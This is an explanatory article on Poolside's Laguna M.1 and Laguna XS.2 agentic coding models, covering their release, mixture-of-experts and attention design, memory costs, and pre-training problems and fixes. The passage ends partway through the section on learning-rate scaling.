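# Poolside's Laguna M.1 and Laguna XS.2 coding models

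## What did Poolside release in April 2026?

On 28 April 2026, the American company Poolside released Laguna M.1 and Laguna XS.2, two large language models for writing software. A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of examples to produce text, including computer code, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Poolside built these two for agentic coding, in which a model reads the files of a project, runs commands and tests, and revises its own changes over many steps with little supervision. According to the company's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), M.1 has 225.8 billion parameters and XS.2 has 33.4 billion. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size.

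Poolside also released previews of two programs for using the models. One, called pool, is a coding agent that runs in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. The other, Shimmer, gives the user a virtual machine in the cloud, with Poolside's agent already installed, for building web apps and other programs.

In *Introducing Laguna XS.2 and Laguna M.1*, Poolside's founders, Kant and Warner (2026), announced that the models were being released "today" and dated their test results to 28 April. OpenRouter's *Poolside* (2026), a listing on a marketplace where developers can access many companies' models, also gives 28 April as the release date for XS.2. Some coverage dates the release to 29 April.

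### The company

Jason Warner, a former chief technology officer of the code-hosting company GitHub, and Eiso Kant, a software entrepreneur, founded Poolside in early 2023. Fortune (2024) described it as Paris-based. By December 2025, according to Globes' *Poolside AI targets Israel’s defense sector*, it had its headquarters in San Francisco, 150 employees in several countries, and contracts with the defence company Raytheon and the US Department of Defense. Such customers often want to run a model on their own machines, sometimes on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. Poolside says in *Laguna XS.2 and M.1*, the technical post that accompanied the release, that it had focused on government and public-sector clients until then. Laguna was its first public release, but Poolside's (2026) release notes list two earlier models, Malibu 2.1 and Malibu 2.2, both from 2025. An applied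 research group of about 60 people built the Laguna models. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion to license Poolside's model-building software and hire 109 staff, according to Dina's (2026) *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*.

### Who could get what on launch day

Poolside put the weights of XS.2 on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, including commercially. People could run the model on their own hardware with Ollama, a program for local models. According to *Laguna XS.2*, Poolside's Hugging Face page for the model, a Mac with 36 GB of memory is enough.

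Developers could use M.1 on remote servers through Poolside's API, which lets a program send text to the model and get text back, or through OpenRouter. Both routes also offered XS.2, and both were free for a limited time. Kant and Warner offered to share M.1's weights on request with small teams at startups, universities and other institutions. Poolside has since published those weights too, under the same licence.

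Anyone with a copy of XS.2 can run it without an internet connection, train it further on private code, and keep using it if Poolside stops supporting it. When M.1 is used through an API, the provider sets the price and can change or withdraw the model, and users must send the code they want repaired to the provider's machines. That requirement can rule out an API for the defence and public-sector customers Poolside had served until then.

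The XS.2 download contains the open weights and what is needed to run them, but Poolside's Hugging Face page lists no public datasets. Users can therefore modify the model, but they cannot repeat its original training or search the training text for a particular document.

### Tokens, experts and the two phases of training

Language models process and generate text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The two Laguna models share a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens. A common English word may be a single token, while a long variable name takes several. The model calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary based on the text so far. The software running the model then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

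In a conventional ("dense") model, every parameter takes part in that calculation every time. The Laguna models instead use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design. Most of their layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component that scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. In XS.2, each token goes through 8 of 256 experts, plus one shared expert that processes every token. Any division of labour among the experts comes from training; nobody assigns one to Python, say, and another to arithmetic.

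A model's active parameters are the ones it uses for any one token. XS.2 has 3 billion of them and M.1 has 23.4 billion, roughly a tenth of the total in each case. The usual shorthand for the total and active counts is 33B-A3B and 225B-A23B. The computation for each token depends mainly on the active parameters, so XS.2 needs about an eighth as much as M.1. Memory use depends on the total, because the next token may go to any of the experts and all of them have to be in memory. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the precision Poolside used to train XS.2, the weights take up about 67 GB for XS.2 and about 450 GB for M.1. The Mac with 36 GB therefore needs a compressed copy of XS.2, and an uncompressed M.1 needs several data-centre chips.

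A model gets its parameters in two phases. In pre-training, software gradually adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in a huge collection of web pages, code and other text. Poolside pre-trained both Laguna models on more than 30 trillion tokens. A pre-trained model can continue a text plausibly, but it has had little preparation for following instructions or using tools. Post-training then develops particular behaviour. Poolside first trained the models to imitate examples, many of them records of coding tasks, and then had them attempt tasks themselves, using automatic checks to determine which attempts earned a reward. The XS.2 that people could download on 28 April was the post-trained model. Poolside promised to release the "base" version, which has only been pre-trained, later.

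### One bug fix, step by step

Poolside released a harness called pool. A harness is a program that gives a language model tools, runs its commands and returns the results. A model by itself only outputs text, so it needs a harness to open files or run tests.

Poolside's page for XS.2 includes a small example of a model and a program working together. The program gives the model a description of one tool (a shell for executing commands) and an instruction to run a command that prints the name of the operating system. The model is expected to output a structured request with the name of the tool and the command to run. The program then adds the command's output to the record, along with an exit code of 0, which conventionally means success, and calls the model again so it can write its answer.

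Fixing a bug takes many rounds of this exchange. For example, a restaurant app's function for splitting a bill might lose a cent, so that three people sharing $10.00 pay $3.33 each, or $9.99 in total. The developer starts pool in the project's folder and describes the problem in a sentence. The session might then go as follows.

1. The harness sends the model the developer's sentence, some standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model outputs a request to search the project for the function's name. The harness runs the search and returns two hits, one in the billing code and one in the code that prints receipts.
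2. The model requests the billing file. The function divides the total by the number of people, rounds, and returns a single amount for everyone.
3. The model requests a run of the project's test suite, a collection of small programs that check whether the code behaves as intended. Every test passes. The bug has survived because all the tests use sums that divide evenly.
4. The model writes a new test, which requires the three shares of $10.00 to add up to $10.00, and runs it. It fails, so the bug is now reproducible.
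5. The model edits the function to return a list of shares, with the spare cent added to the first. The new test passes, but an old one now crashes: the receipt code still expects a single amount.
6. The model reads the error message, opens the receipt file, changes it to print each share, and runs the whole suite again. Everything passes. The model outputs a short summary with no further request for a tool, and the harness hands control back to the developer.

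A trajectory is the full record of such an attempt, including the model's output, the tool calls and their results. The test suite acts as a verifier when it is used to determine whether an attempt succeeded. It can only check behavior that someone has written a test for. In the example, the faulty code passed the suite at step 3 and would have kept passing without the new test.

The person running the agent decides how much it may do without asking. Poolside's current documentation describes approval prompts, permissions, sandboxes (closed-off environments that limit what a command can reach), and a mode in which the developer reviews a plan before the agent changes any code.

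The example took about ten tool calls. In its own tests Poolside allowed up to 500 steps per task, and at that length the context window, the number of tokens a model can take into account at once, starts to matter. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness has to resend the record of the session each time, and the record grows with every file and every page of test output. OpenRouter lists XS.2 with a window of 131,072 tokens and a maximum response of about 8,000. If each step adds 1,500 tokens, the window is full after about 87 steps, unless the harness shortens the record. Four weeks after the release, Poolside's Randery announced in *Long context update* an extension to 256K tokens for both models. Poolside now gives the larger figure even in its April release notes, but OpenRouter listed XS.2 with the smaller window at launch.

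Poolside published the pool harness along with the models because it had used pool to run the agents during the last part of post-training and during evaluation, so the models had extensive training with its tools and formats. A user who connects XS.2 to another harness is running it under somewhat different conditions, although Poolside did include trajectories from several outside harnesses in the training data.

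### Why the larger model is the older one

The numbers in the names reflect the order in which Poolside designed the models. OpenRouter's listing describes XS.2 as the second generation in the XS size class; by the same scheme, M.1 belongs to the first generation. M.1 finished pre-training at the end of 2025. Poolside then revised the design and the choice of training data based on what had gone wrong with M.1, and began pre-training XS.2 five weeks before the release, around 24 March 2026.

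Poolside released the two models together because it post-trained them in parallel, with nearly the same recipe. M.1's architecture and most of its training on text are older than XS.2's, but its training as an agent is about as recent.

Poolside's statements about when work on XS.2 began appear inconsistent. In its technical report, the company says the work started "just after" M.1's pre-training ended, which implies a start around the end of 2025. It also says the model took five weeks "from inception to delivery", which implies a start in late March 2026, nearly three months later. Most likely, design work and small-scale experiments began early in 2026, and the five weeks cover only the main training run and what came after it. Kant and Warner's wording supports this, since they say only that pre-training began five weeks before the release.

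Kant and Warner described M.1 as a generation behind XS.2 but still "our most capable model by far". The launch-day scores support the first claim better than the second. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering tasks, Poolside reported 46.9% for M.1 and 44.5% for XS.2, a small gap given that M.1 has nearly eight times as many active parameters. M.1 had a larger lead on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests tasks in a command-line environment, scoring 40.7% against 30.1%. In the same results, XS.2 beat Google's Gemma 4 on three of four tests.

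## How are the two models built?

Both Laguna models are transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models today. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which changes it a little. XS.2 has 40 layers, and its lists are 2,048 numbers long. After the last layer, the model uses the newest token's list to calculate the probabilities for the next token.

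Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part, which contains the experts, then processes each token separately. Each part adds its output to the list it received, so information from early layers can reach the last one even if the layers in between don't use it.

### One token through one layer of XS.2

Suppose the model is editing the receipt code in the restaurant app from the earlier example, and has just written the name of the bill-splitting function and an opening bracket. To fill in the arguments correctly, it needs the function's definition, which is in the billing file that the harness returned several thousand tokens earlier.

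The attention part calculates three shorter lists of 128 numbers each from every token's list: a query, a key and a value. It compares the bracket's query with the key of each earlier token by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. A higher sum means a closer match. The layer converts the sums into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the values of the earlier tokens. If training has gone well, the bracket's query matches the keys from the function's definition, so the average contains information about the arguments. Each layer has many parallel units, called heads, that make these comparisons with different queries.

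The bracket's list, with the attention output added, then goes to the router. The router calculates one number for each of the 256 experts, and a function called a sigmoid squeezes each number into a score between 0 and 1. The eight experts with the highest scores process the list, and the router divides their scores by the total to get weights. If the scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, they add up to 4.0, so the top expert gets a weight of 0.225 and the last one 0.05. The layer adds up the eight outputs using these weights, multiplies the sum by 2.5, and adds the output of the shared expert:

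output = shared expert + 2.5 × (weighted sum of the 8 selected experts)

The weights of the eight selected experts add up to 1, so without the factor of 2.5 these experts together would count about as much as the shared expert alone. Poolside introduced the factor with XS.2, following models from DeepSeek and NVIDIA.

XS.2 selects experts for each token in 39 of its 40 layers, so a token passes through 312 of the model's 9,984 routed experts. All the routed experts together hold about 31.4 billion of the model's 33.4 billion parameters, but each token uses only about 1 billion of the experts' parameters. Every token uses all 1.4 billion attention parameters, which make up nearly half of the 3 billion parameters active for each token.

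### Keeping the experts evenly busy

Left alone, a router tends to favour a few experts. Those experts get more training, improve faster and attract still more tokens, while the rest learn little but still take up memory. The imbalance also slows large training runs, which spread the experts over several chips, because the chips with idle experts have to wait for the ones with busy experts.

The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, a penalty that training tries to keep low along with the model's prediction errors. For N experts, the version that Poolside adopted is

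penalty = N × (f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + f_N p_N)

where f is the share of tokens that went to an expert and p is the average score the router gave it. With four experts and one choice per token, a perfectly even router has f and p at 0.25 for each expert, and the penalty is 1. If every token goes to the same expert with a score of 1, the penalty is 4. Training cannot adjust f directly, because it is a count, but it can lower p, and the formula pushes p down hardest for the busiest experts.

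The penalty's effect depends on which tokens are counted. Training software often calculates the penalty separately for each small group of texts on a chip, and a group may contain only code. The penalty then pushes the router to spread code evenly over all the experts, which prevents any of them from specialising in it. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, proposed counting over the whole batch of texts in a training step. In a 15-billion-parameter model, this raised the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 48.1 to 54.3, and on the general-knowledge test MMLU from 60.0 to 60.8. In a smaller model, a random sample from the whole batch worked almost as well as the full count, although it was no larger than one of the original small groups, so the gain came mainly from the variety of the texts rather than the number of tokens. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical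 Report* cites this method for XS.2, with the count covering the whole batch except for padding (filler tokens that bring texts to equal length).

Many other recent open models use a different method. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced it because the penalty can pull the parameters away from the values that give the best predictions. The method gives each expert a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when selecting experts. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of overused experts and raises that of underused ones. The bias affects only which experts the router selects, and the weights for combining their outputs still come from the original scores.

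### Which method did Poolside use for M.1?

Poolside's documents conflict on whether M.1 was trained with an auxiliary load-balancing loss. *Laguna M.1*, Poolside's Hugging Face page for the larger model, lists "auxiliary-loss-free load balancing" among its features, and Hugging Face's *release notes* (2026) for 28 April apply the same label to the whole Laguna family. In the technical report, however, Poolside writes that about 5% of the tokens in M.1's training were padding and that the software mistakenly included them in the load-balancing loss, so M.1 must have had such a loss. When Poolside compares its learning-rate experiments with the Chinese model Kimi K2, it also lists Kimi's auxiliary-loss-free balancing as one of the differences.

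The label probably comes from the structure of the model files. The developer linuxid10t, who converted M.1 to run on ordinary computers, reports in *Laguna-M.1-GGUF* that the files contain a bias for every expert, which the router adds only when selecting experts, as in the auxiliary-loss-free method. But this does not prove that Poolside used the biases in training. The published code for XS.2 starts them at zero, and they have no effect if they all stay at zero.

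A model can also use a balancing loss and a bias together. Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, lists DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.3 as models that do so, and classes M.1 as trained with a balancing loss, based on Poolside's report. The account of the padding fault is too specific to be a likely mistake, so M.1 almost certainly had a load-balancing loss, and the label on its page is wrong or at least misleading. It is unclear whether a bias also helped, but anyone with the weights could check the stored bias values. If they differ between experts, the bias played some part.

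### Why the first layer has no experts

The first layer of XS.2 has no router, so a single dense network processes every token. Poolside says this is for "training stability". The practice dates back at least to DeepSeekMoE, a 2024 design from which Poolside also took the shared expert. According to Hernanz, DeepSeekMoE's developers found that the first layer took longer than the others to balance the load across its experts.

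Hernanz's experiments suggest why early routers are difficult. He trained small models with two optimizers, the procedures that use a model's errors to adjust its parameters. He compared AdamW, long the standard choice, with Muon, which Poolside used for both Laguna models. With Muon, the lists of numbers arriving at the first router were much more alike. Their average similarity was about 0.4, compared with 0.07 for AdamW, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. A router that receives similar lists gives similar scores, so most tokens went to the same experts. Early in training, the busiest expert averaged four to seven times an equal share of tokens. When Hernanz subtracted the average list from each token's list before routing, the overload disappeared.

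Hernanz's models already had one dense layer before the first router, so a dense layer does not solve the problem by itself. They were also small, with at most 108 million active parameters, and he balanced most of them with a bias, whereas XS.2 uses a balancing loss. M.1's first three layers are dense. Poolside reduced this to one for XS.2 and reports no stability problems in pre-training that model, though it had also changed several other things after the failures with M.1.

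### M.1 beside XS.2

M.1 has the same basic parts as XS.2, but more of them, and it uses a simpler form of attention. The table combines Poolside's figures with details that linuxid10t read from M.1's configuration file, including the length of its lists, the size of its experts and the type of gate.

| | Laguna M.1 | Laguna XS.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total / active parameters | 225.8B / 23.4B | 33.4B / 3B |
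| Layers | 70 | 40 |
| Dense layers / layers with experts | 3 / 67 | 1 / 39 |
| Numbers in each token's list | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Routed experts per layer | 256 | 256 |
| Selected for each token | 16 | 8 |
| Shared experts per layer | 1 | 1 |
| Internal width of an expert | 1,024 | 512 |
| Factor on routed output | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Attention | global in all 70 layers | global in 10 layers, last 512 tokens in 30 |
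| Query heads per layer | 64 | 48 in global layers, 64 in windowed layers |
| Key-value heads per layer | 8 | 8 |
| Attention gate | one per number | one per head |
| Rotary position encoding | all of each head | half of each head in global layers, all in windowed layers |

An M.1 expert has four times as many parameters as an XS.2 expert because its input and internal widths are both twice as large. M.1 also selects twice as many experts in each layer and has nearly twice as many layers. The remaining rows concern attention, which Poolside redesigned for XS.2.

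### How the attention works

All 70 layers of M.1 use global attention, which compares the newest token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens in the context window. The model can therefore retrieve a detail from anywhere in that window, but each new token takes more computation than the last.

Sliding-window attention limits the comparison to the most recent tokens. In XS.2, the window is 512 tokens, or roughly a page of code. The layers in XS.2 repeat a pattern of one global layer followed by three windowed ones. In the restaurant example, the billing file is thousands of tokens before the bracket, so a windowed layer cannot reach it directly. A global layer can add information from the file to the bracket's list, and the windowed layers that follow can then use it.

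Grouped-query attention lets several query heads share one set of keys and values. XS.2 has 8 key-value heads in every layer, with 48 query heads in the global layers (six per key-value head) and 64 in the windowed ones (eight per key-value head). This lets the model store far fewer keys and values while still making many different comparisons.

Raschka writes in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* that many models, including Gemma 4, mix global and windowed layers, but XS.2 is unusual in varying the number of query heads. He explains that Poolside gave the global layers fewer heads because they require more computation. At the end of a 131,072-token session, a global layer with 48 heads makes about 6.3 million comparisons between queries and keys for each new token, while a windowed layer with 64 heads makes about 33,000, so the extra heads in the windowed layers add very little computation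 at that length. Poolside's later Laguna 2.1 models also have head counts that vary by layer, according to NVIDIA's documentation.

Gating controls how much each head contributes. After a head has averaged the values, the layer multiplies the result by a number calculated from the current token's list, and a number close to zero switches the head off for that token. XS.2 calculates one such number per head, while M.1 calculates one for each of the 128 numbers in every head's output, or 8,192 per layer. These finer gates use about 2.3 billion parameters. Without them, M.1's total would be about 223.5 billion instead of the 225.8 billion Poolside reports, so linuxid10t's reading of the gate type is very likely correct.

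Poolside calls the gating of attention heads "sigmoid gating" on its XS.2 page, but its technical report and the documentation for vLLM, a program for running models on servers, both describe the function as softplus. A sigmoid's output never exceeds 1, so it could only weaken a head, while softplus has no upper limit and can also strengthen one. Softplus is more likely to be correct, because the vLLM developers had to write working code for the model.

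Rotary position encoding makes the comparison between a query and a key depend on how far apart their tokens are. The layer pairs up the numbers in each query and key and rotates each pair, like the hand of a clock, by an angle that depends on the token's position. When the layer compares two tokens, their positions affect the result only through the difference between their angles, which is the same for tokens 1,000 and 1,010 as for tokens 50,000 and 50,010.

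The pairs rotate at different speeds, and a setting called the base determines the slowest speed. XS.2 has a base of 10,000 in its windowed layers and 500,000 in its global layers, where slower rotation helps to tell long distances apart. The global layers rotate only 64 of the 128 numbers in each head. The other 64 can match on content regardless of distance, which may help the model find a function's definition anywhere in the session.

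### What the windows save in memory

The model uses the keys and values of earlier tokens to process each new token. The KV cache stores them so that the model does not have to recalculate them. The cache does not store queries, because the model uses a token's query only while processing that token.

In each layer, XS.2 stores a key and a value for each of the 8 key-value heads, with 128 numbers in each. That is 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers per token. Poolside stores them in one byte each (a format called FP8), so each layer needs 2,048 bytes per token. With a full window of 131,072 tokens, the sum is:

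- 10 global layers: 10 × 2,048 × 131,072 bytes, or about 2.7 GB
- 30 windowed layers: 30 × 2,048 × 512 bytes, or about 0.03 GB
- 40 global layers, for comparison: 40 × 2,048 × 131,072 bytes, or about 10.7 GB

Windowed attention saves about 8 GB of memory, a large amount on a 36 GB Mac that also has to hold a compressed copy of the weights. Once a session passes 512 tokens, the windowed layers need no more memory because the software can discard the oldest keys and values as new ones arrive, so only the cache for the ten global layers keeps growing. With the later context window of 262,144 tokens, the full cache takes about 5.4 GB, compared with 21.5 GB if all forty layers were global.

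Grouped-query attention saves even more memory. If each of the 48 query heads in the ten global layers had its own keys and values, storing them for those layers alone would take 16.1 GB at 131,072 tokens.

M.1 stores the same 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, but all 70 of its layers are global. At one byte per number, a session of 131,072 tokens takes up about 18.8 GB, seven times as much as with XS.2. A company serving M.1 needs that much memory for each long session running at the same time.

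### Do the windows make the model worse?

A windowed layer has access to less information than a global one, so windowing could lower the model's quality. Poolside tested this with an ablation, an experiment that changes parts of a design step by step to measure their effect. It trained six versions of a smaller model with 22 layers and 16.6 billion parameters (2.3 billion active). The first version used global attention in every layer, much like M.1, and each later version added another change to the previous one.

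The scores below are averages over ten standard tests at 4K tokens, and over four long-text tasks each at 32K and 128K. Higher is better.

| Version | 4K | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global attention in every layer | 0.5389 | 0.308 | 0.290 |
| + three in four layers limited to 1,024 tokens | 0.5292 | 0.274 | 0.267 |
| + one gate per head, base of 10,000 in windowed layers | 0.5328 | 0.267 | 0.272 |
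| + half-rotary encoding in global layers | 0.5425 | 0.266 | 0.284 |
| + window cut to 512 tokens | 0.5449 | 0.285 | 0.304 |
| + 48 and 64 query heads, one dense layer (final design) | 0.5455 | 0.305 | 0.296 |

The final design did about as well as global attention, scoring slightly better at 4K and 128K and slightly worse at 32K. To measure how much the 4K average varies by chance, Poolside trained the starting version five more times and found a standard deviation of about 0.0026. Poolside treats differences below 0.005 as noise, and the final design's lead at 4K is just above that, at 0.0066. But both runs vary by chance, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.0037, and the lead is less than twice that. This is weak evidence that the final design is better, and fairly good evidence that it is not much worse on short texts.

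The long-text results are harder to judge, because Poolside reports no repeat runs for them and each average covers only four tasks. Scores rose by about 0.02 at both 32K and 128K when Poolside cut the window from 1,024 to 512 tokens, even though a smaller window gives the model less to work with. The smaller window may help, perhaps because the global layers then handle more of the long-range work, but chance could also produce a rise of that size. After the final step, the 32K score was 0.020 higher and the 128K score was 0.008 lower.

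Adding the windows seemed to hurt at first. Scores fell at all three lengths, by 0.0097, 0.034 and 0.023, and recovered only as Poolside made the other changes. Poolside's results do not include a model that combines those other changes with global attention in every layer. Such a model might have scored higher than the final design, which would mean that the windows still lowered scores but the other changes made up for it. The last step also changed both the number of query heads and, it appears, the number of dense layers, so its effect cannot be attributed to either one alone.

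The comparison still helped Poolside decide, because it suggested that the company could cut the cache of XS.2 to about a quarter with no clear loss on these tests. However, the test model was only half the size of XS.2, and Poolside trained each version on 335 billion tokens before the long-text stages, about 1% of what XS.2 received. The tested models had also only been through pre-training. One of the tests, APTBench, is meant to measure a model's potential as an agent, but none had a model repair a real project over hundreds of steps, where missing a detail from 100,000 tokens earlier could spoil the result.

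## How were the models pre-trained, and how was XS.2 ready in five weeks?

Pre-training repeats a short procedure, called a step, about a million times. The software takes a batch of texts, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, and calculates the loss, a number that is high when the model gave the correct tokens low probabilities. It then calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. The optimizer uses the gradient to change all the parameters a little, and a setting called the learning rate controls the size of the change.

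Each batch for XS.2 held 24 million tokens, according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, so a run of 30 trillion tokens takes about 1.25 million steps. Poolside used 2,048 Nvidia H200 chips for XS.2 and 6,144 for M.1.

### How much computing did the runs take?

A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter per token: two to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and four to calculate the gradient. With 30 trillion tokens, this gives:

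- M.1: 6 × 23.4 billion × 30 trillion, or about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations
- XS.2: 6 × 3 billion × 30 trillion, or about 5.4 × 10²³ operations

The true totals are somewhat higher, because the rule leaves out the comparisons between queries and keys and because Poolside reports "more than" 30 trillion tokens. The comparisons add perhaps 10 to 15% at the text length Poolside used.

An H200 can perform at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Real training runs are slower because the chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Well-tuned runs of dense models often reach about 40% of the maximum, and mixture-of-experts models tend to do worse because their tokens must move between chips. Poolside gives no efficiency figure for either model, so the table shows the days of computing at three plausible efficiencies.

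| Share of peak speed | M.1 on 6,144 chips | XS.2 on 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 days | 15 days |
| 30% | 27 days | 10 days |
| 40% | 20 days | 8 days |

Even if the chips ran at only 20% of their peak speed, pre-training XS.2 would take less than half of the five weeks. It would take all 35 days only if they ran at about 9%, which would be very poor. The five-week figure is therefore plausible, and it leaves two to four weeks for everything after the main run.

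### Dividing the model among the chips

Poolside did most of the calculations with 16-bit numbers, but kept a master copy of the parameters in 32 bits so that very small changes would not be lost to rounding. The master copy takes up 134 GB for XS.2, nearly all of an H200 chip's 141 GB of memory, and about 900 GB for M.1. The training software therefore splits each model over many chips. It also runs several copies of the split model in parallel on different texts and combines their gradients at every step.

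Each group of eight chips holds a layer's 256 experts, 32 per chip. When the router selects an expert on another chip, the token's list of numbers has to travel there and the result has to come back, in every layer with experts. Poolside wrote its own code to make these transfers while the calculations run. On each chip, 8 of the 132 processing units fetch tokens from the neighbouring chips in order of expert, and the other units start on an expert as soon as its tokens arrive. Poolside also reserves five units for exchanging data between copies and other groups of chips. Moving data can therefore occupy up to a tenth of a chip's units, but the rest spend less time idle.

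### How the Muon optimizer works

AdamW keeps two running averages for every parameter and adjusts each parameter separately. Muon treats a whole matrix of parameters as one object. A matrix is a grid of numbers that a layer uses to turn one list into another, and those in an XS.2 expert measure 2,048 by 512. For each matrix, Muon does the following at every step:

1. It adds the new gradient to a fading sum of earlier gradients, called momentum, so that the accidents of individual batches partly cancel out.
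2. It combines that sum with the newest gradient again, a refinement called Nesterov momentum that anticipates where the sum is heading.
3. It orthogonalizes the result, as explained below.
4. It multiplies the outcome by the learning rate and subtracts it from the parameters.

A matrix stretches lists of numbers by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. In a gradient matrix, a few directions usually have much larger singular values than the rest, so a plain update would change the model mainly in those directions. Orthogonalizing keeps the directions but brings all the singular values close to 1, so the weaker directions, which may come from rarer patterns in the text, get changes about as large as the stronger ones.

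Calculating the singular values directly would be slow, so Muon uses the Newton–Schulz method, which needs only matrix multiplication, the operation that these chips do best. The simplest version scales the matrix down, then repeatedly replaces each singular value s with 1.5s − 0.5s³. Values of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.986 and 0.437 after one round, and 1.000 and 0.996 after five. Poolside changes the coefficients from round to round, which brings small values up to 1 faster.

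*Gram Newton-Schulz*, an article about a faster version of the method, explains that Muon reaches a given loss in fewer steps than AdamW but needs more computation per step. The computation for the multiplications grows with the cube of the matrix size, so a matrix twice as wide and twice as tall takes eight times as much.

Muon is also harder to divide among chips. As NVIDIA explains, each chip in an AdamW run can store and update its own slice of the parameters, because each parameter's update is calculated independently. Muon's Newton–Schulz calculation, however, requires the whole matrix. The simplest solution is to have every chip with a slice collect the full matrix and run the same calculation, but most of that work is redundant. Poolside instead assigns each matrix to one of the chips that share it. That chip gathers the full gradient, runs Newton–Schulz once and sends the slices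 of the result back to the others, while different chips process other matrices. This takes more communication, but Poolside overlaps much of it with the calculations. During M.1's pre-training, the optimizer took less than 1% of each step's time.

In early small-scale experiments, Poolside found that Muon reached the same loss as AdamW in about 15% fewer steps. It did not train a second M.1 with AdamW to check this. If both figures hold for M.1, Muon cut the computing time needed to reach a given loss by about 14%. Because Poolside fixed the number of tokens, the benefit would have been a lower final loss rather than an earlier finish. The memory saving is more certain, because Muon stores one extra number per parameter where AdamW stores two. At four bytes each, that is about 900 GB less for every copy of M.1.

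### What went wrong with M.1

Poolside's preliminary experiments with Muon ended in expert collapse, in which experts stop being useful. The cause was weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large by shrinking them slightly at every step, by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a fixed coefficient. Muon normally runs with a learning rate about ten times as high as AdamW's, so with the usual coefficient, the matrices trained with Muon shrank about ten times as fast as the parameters trained with AdamW. With a coefficient of 0.1, for example, decay alone removes 5% of a parameter's value in 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0005, and 39% at a learning rate of 0.005.

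The collapse began after about 450 billion tokens and spread one by one through the first three layers with experts until training failed. Poolside fixed it by switching to Moonlight, a published variant of Muon that rescales updates so that it can use AdamW's learning rates. The main runs in the attention experiments described earlier used 335 billion tokens, too few to reveal a collapse that starts so late. Short experiments can compare designs, but they are weak evidence that a design will stay stable for 30 trillion tokens.

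The second fault was a rounding error in the output layer, which calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary. Poolside had split this layer among several chips. Each chip calculated its part of the gradient for the rest of the model, and the software then added the parts together. By default it added them in BF16, a 16-bit format accurate to only two or three decimal digits, in which 256 + 1 comes out as 256.

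That precision is often good enough, but M.1's scores kept drifting upwards. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so raising all of them by the same amount leaves the predictions and the loss unchanged, and nothing else in Poolside's training held the scores down. The rounding errors grew with the scores and spread from the output layer back through the whole model. Poolside addressed this by adding up these gradients in 32 bits, which made the drift harmless but didn't stop it. Poolside did not use the penalty on large scores that some other developers add.

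The third fault involved the padding mentioned earlier, which made up about 5% of M.1's training tokens. All padding tokens start as the same list of numbers and do not mix with the surrounding text in attention, so they are still identical when they reach the router, which sends them all to the same place. Poolside describes this as a single expert, but M.1 selects 16 experts for each token, so the padding presumably went to the same 16. An equal share for each expert is 16/256, or 6.25% of the tokens. If the real text were spread evenly, the padding would raise the load on those 16 experts to about 1.75 times an equal share. The balancing penalty would then push real text away from them. For XS.2, Poolside made the router skip padding, and further experiments confirmed that this made routing more stable.

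Poolside also had to deal with defective hardware. All copies of the model start out identical and apply the same combined gradient, so their parameters should stay identical bit for bit. To check this, the software periodically compares hashes of the copies, which are short codes that almost certainly differ if any of the data differs. In one run, the size of the overall gradient shot up to about a million, and Poolside traced the fault to a single machine that was making arithmetic errors without reporting them. The same machine had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs because the numbers inside the model were smaller. Error correction in memory chips would catch a flipped bit, but it does not cover the circuits that do the arithmetic.

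The hash checks also revealed software bugs. Parts of Newton–Schulz gave slightly different results on different chips, and the code for saving checkpoints left one copy with a 64-bit optimizer setting while the others used 32 bits. But the checks can only detect faults that make the copies differ. The rounding error in the output layer would go undetected if it affected every copy equally, and an error in one machine's gradient can reach all the copies when the software combines the gradients.

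Poolside reports no stability problems in the pre-training of XS.2, which had these fixes from the start.

### Choosing a learning rate for XS.2

A learning rate that is too low makes the model learn slowly and end up worse than it could have been, while one that is too high makes training unstable. It was impractical for Poolside to test several rates on the full run, so it looked for a formula that would predict the best one from smaller runs.

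The best learning rate also depends on how the rate changes during training. M.1 used a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually throughout the run, so the length of the run has to be fixed in advance. For XS.2, Poolside switched to a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the rate rises to its peak, stays there for most of the run, and falls to 5% of the peak over the last 30% of the steps. Researchers can save the model during the stable phase and try several data mixes from that point, each with its own short decay. In Poolside's experiments, though, this schedule sometimes did worse than a well-tuned cosine schedule if the peak was poorly chosen.

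Poolside trained MoE models of four sizes, from 2 to 16 billion parameters in total (0.3 to 2.2 billion active), with six learning rates between 0.00008 and 0.006. It fitted a curve to each combination to describe how the loss fell as the number of tokens grew. For each model size and number of tokens, it then fitted a parabola to the losses at the different learning rates and took the lowest point as the best rate, discarding parabolas too flat to have a clear minimum. A regression on these best rates gave

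lr = 10^4.488 × N^−0.4639 × D^−0.2661

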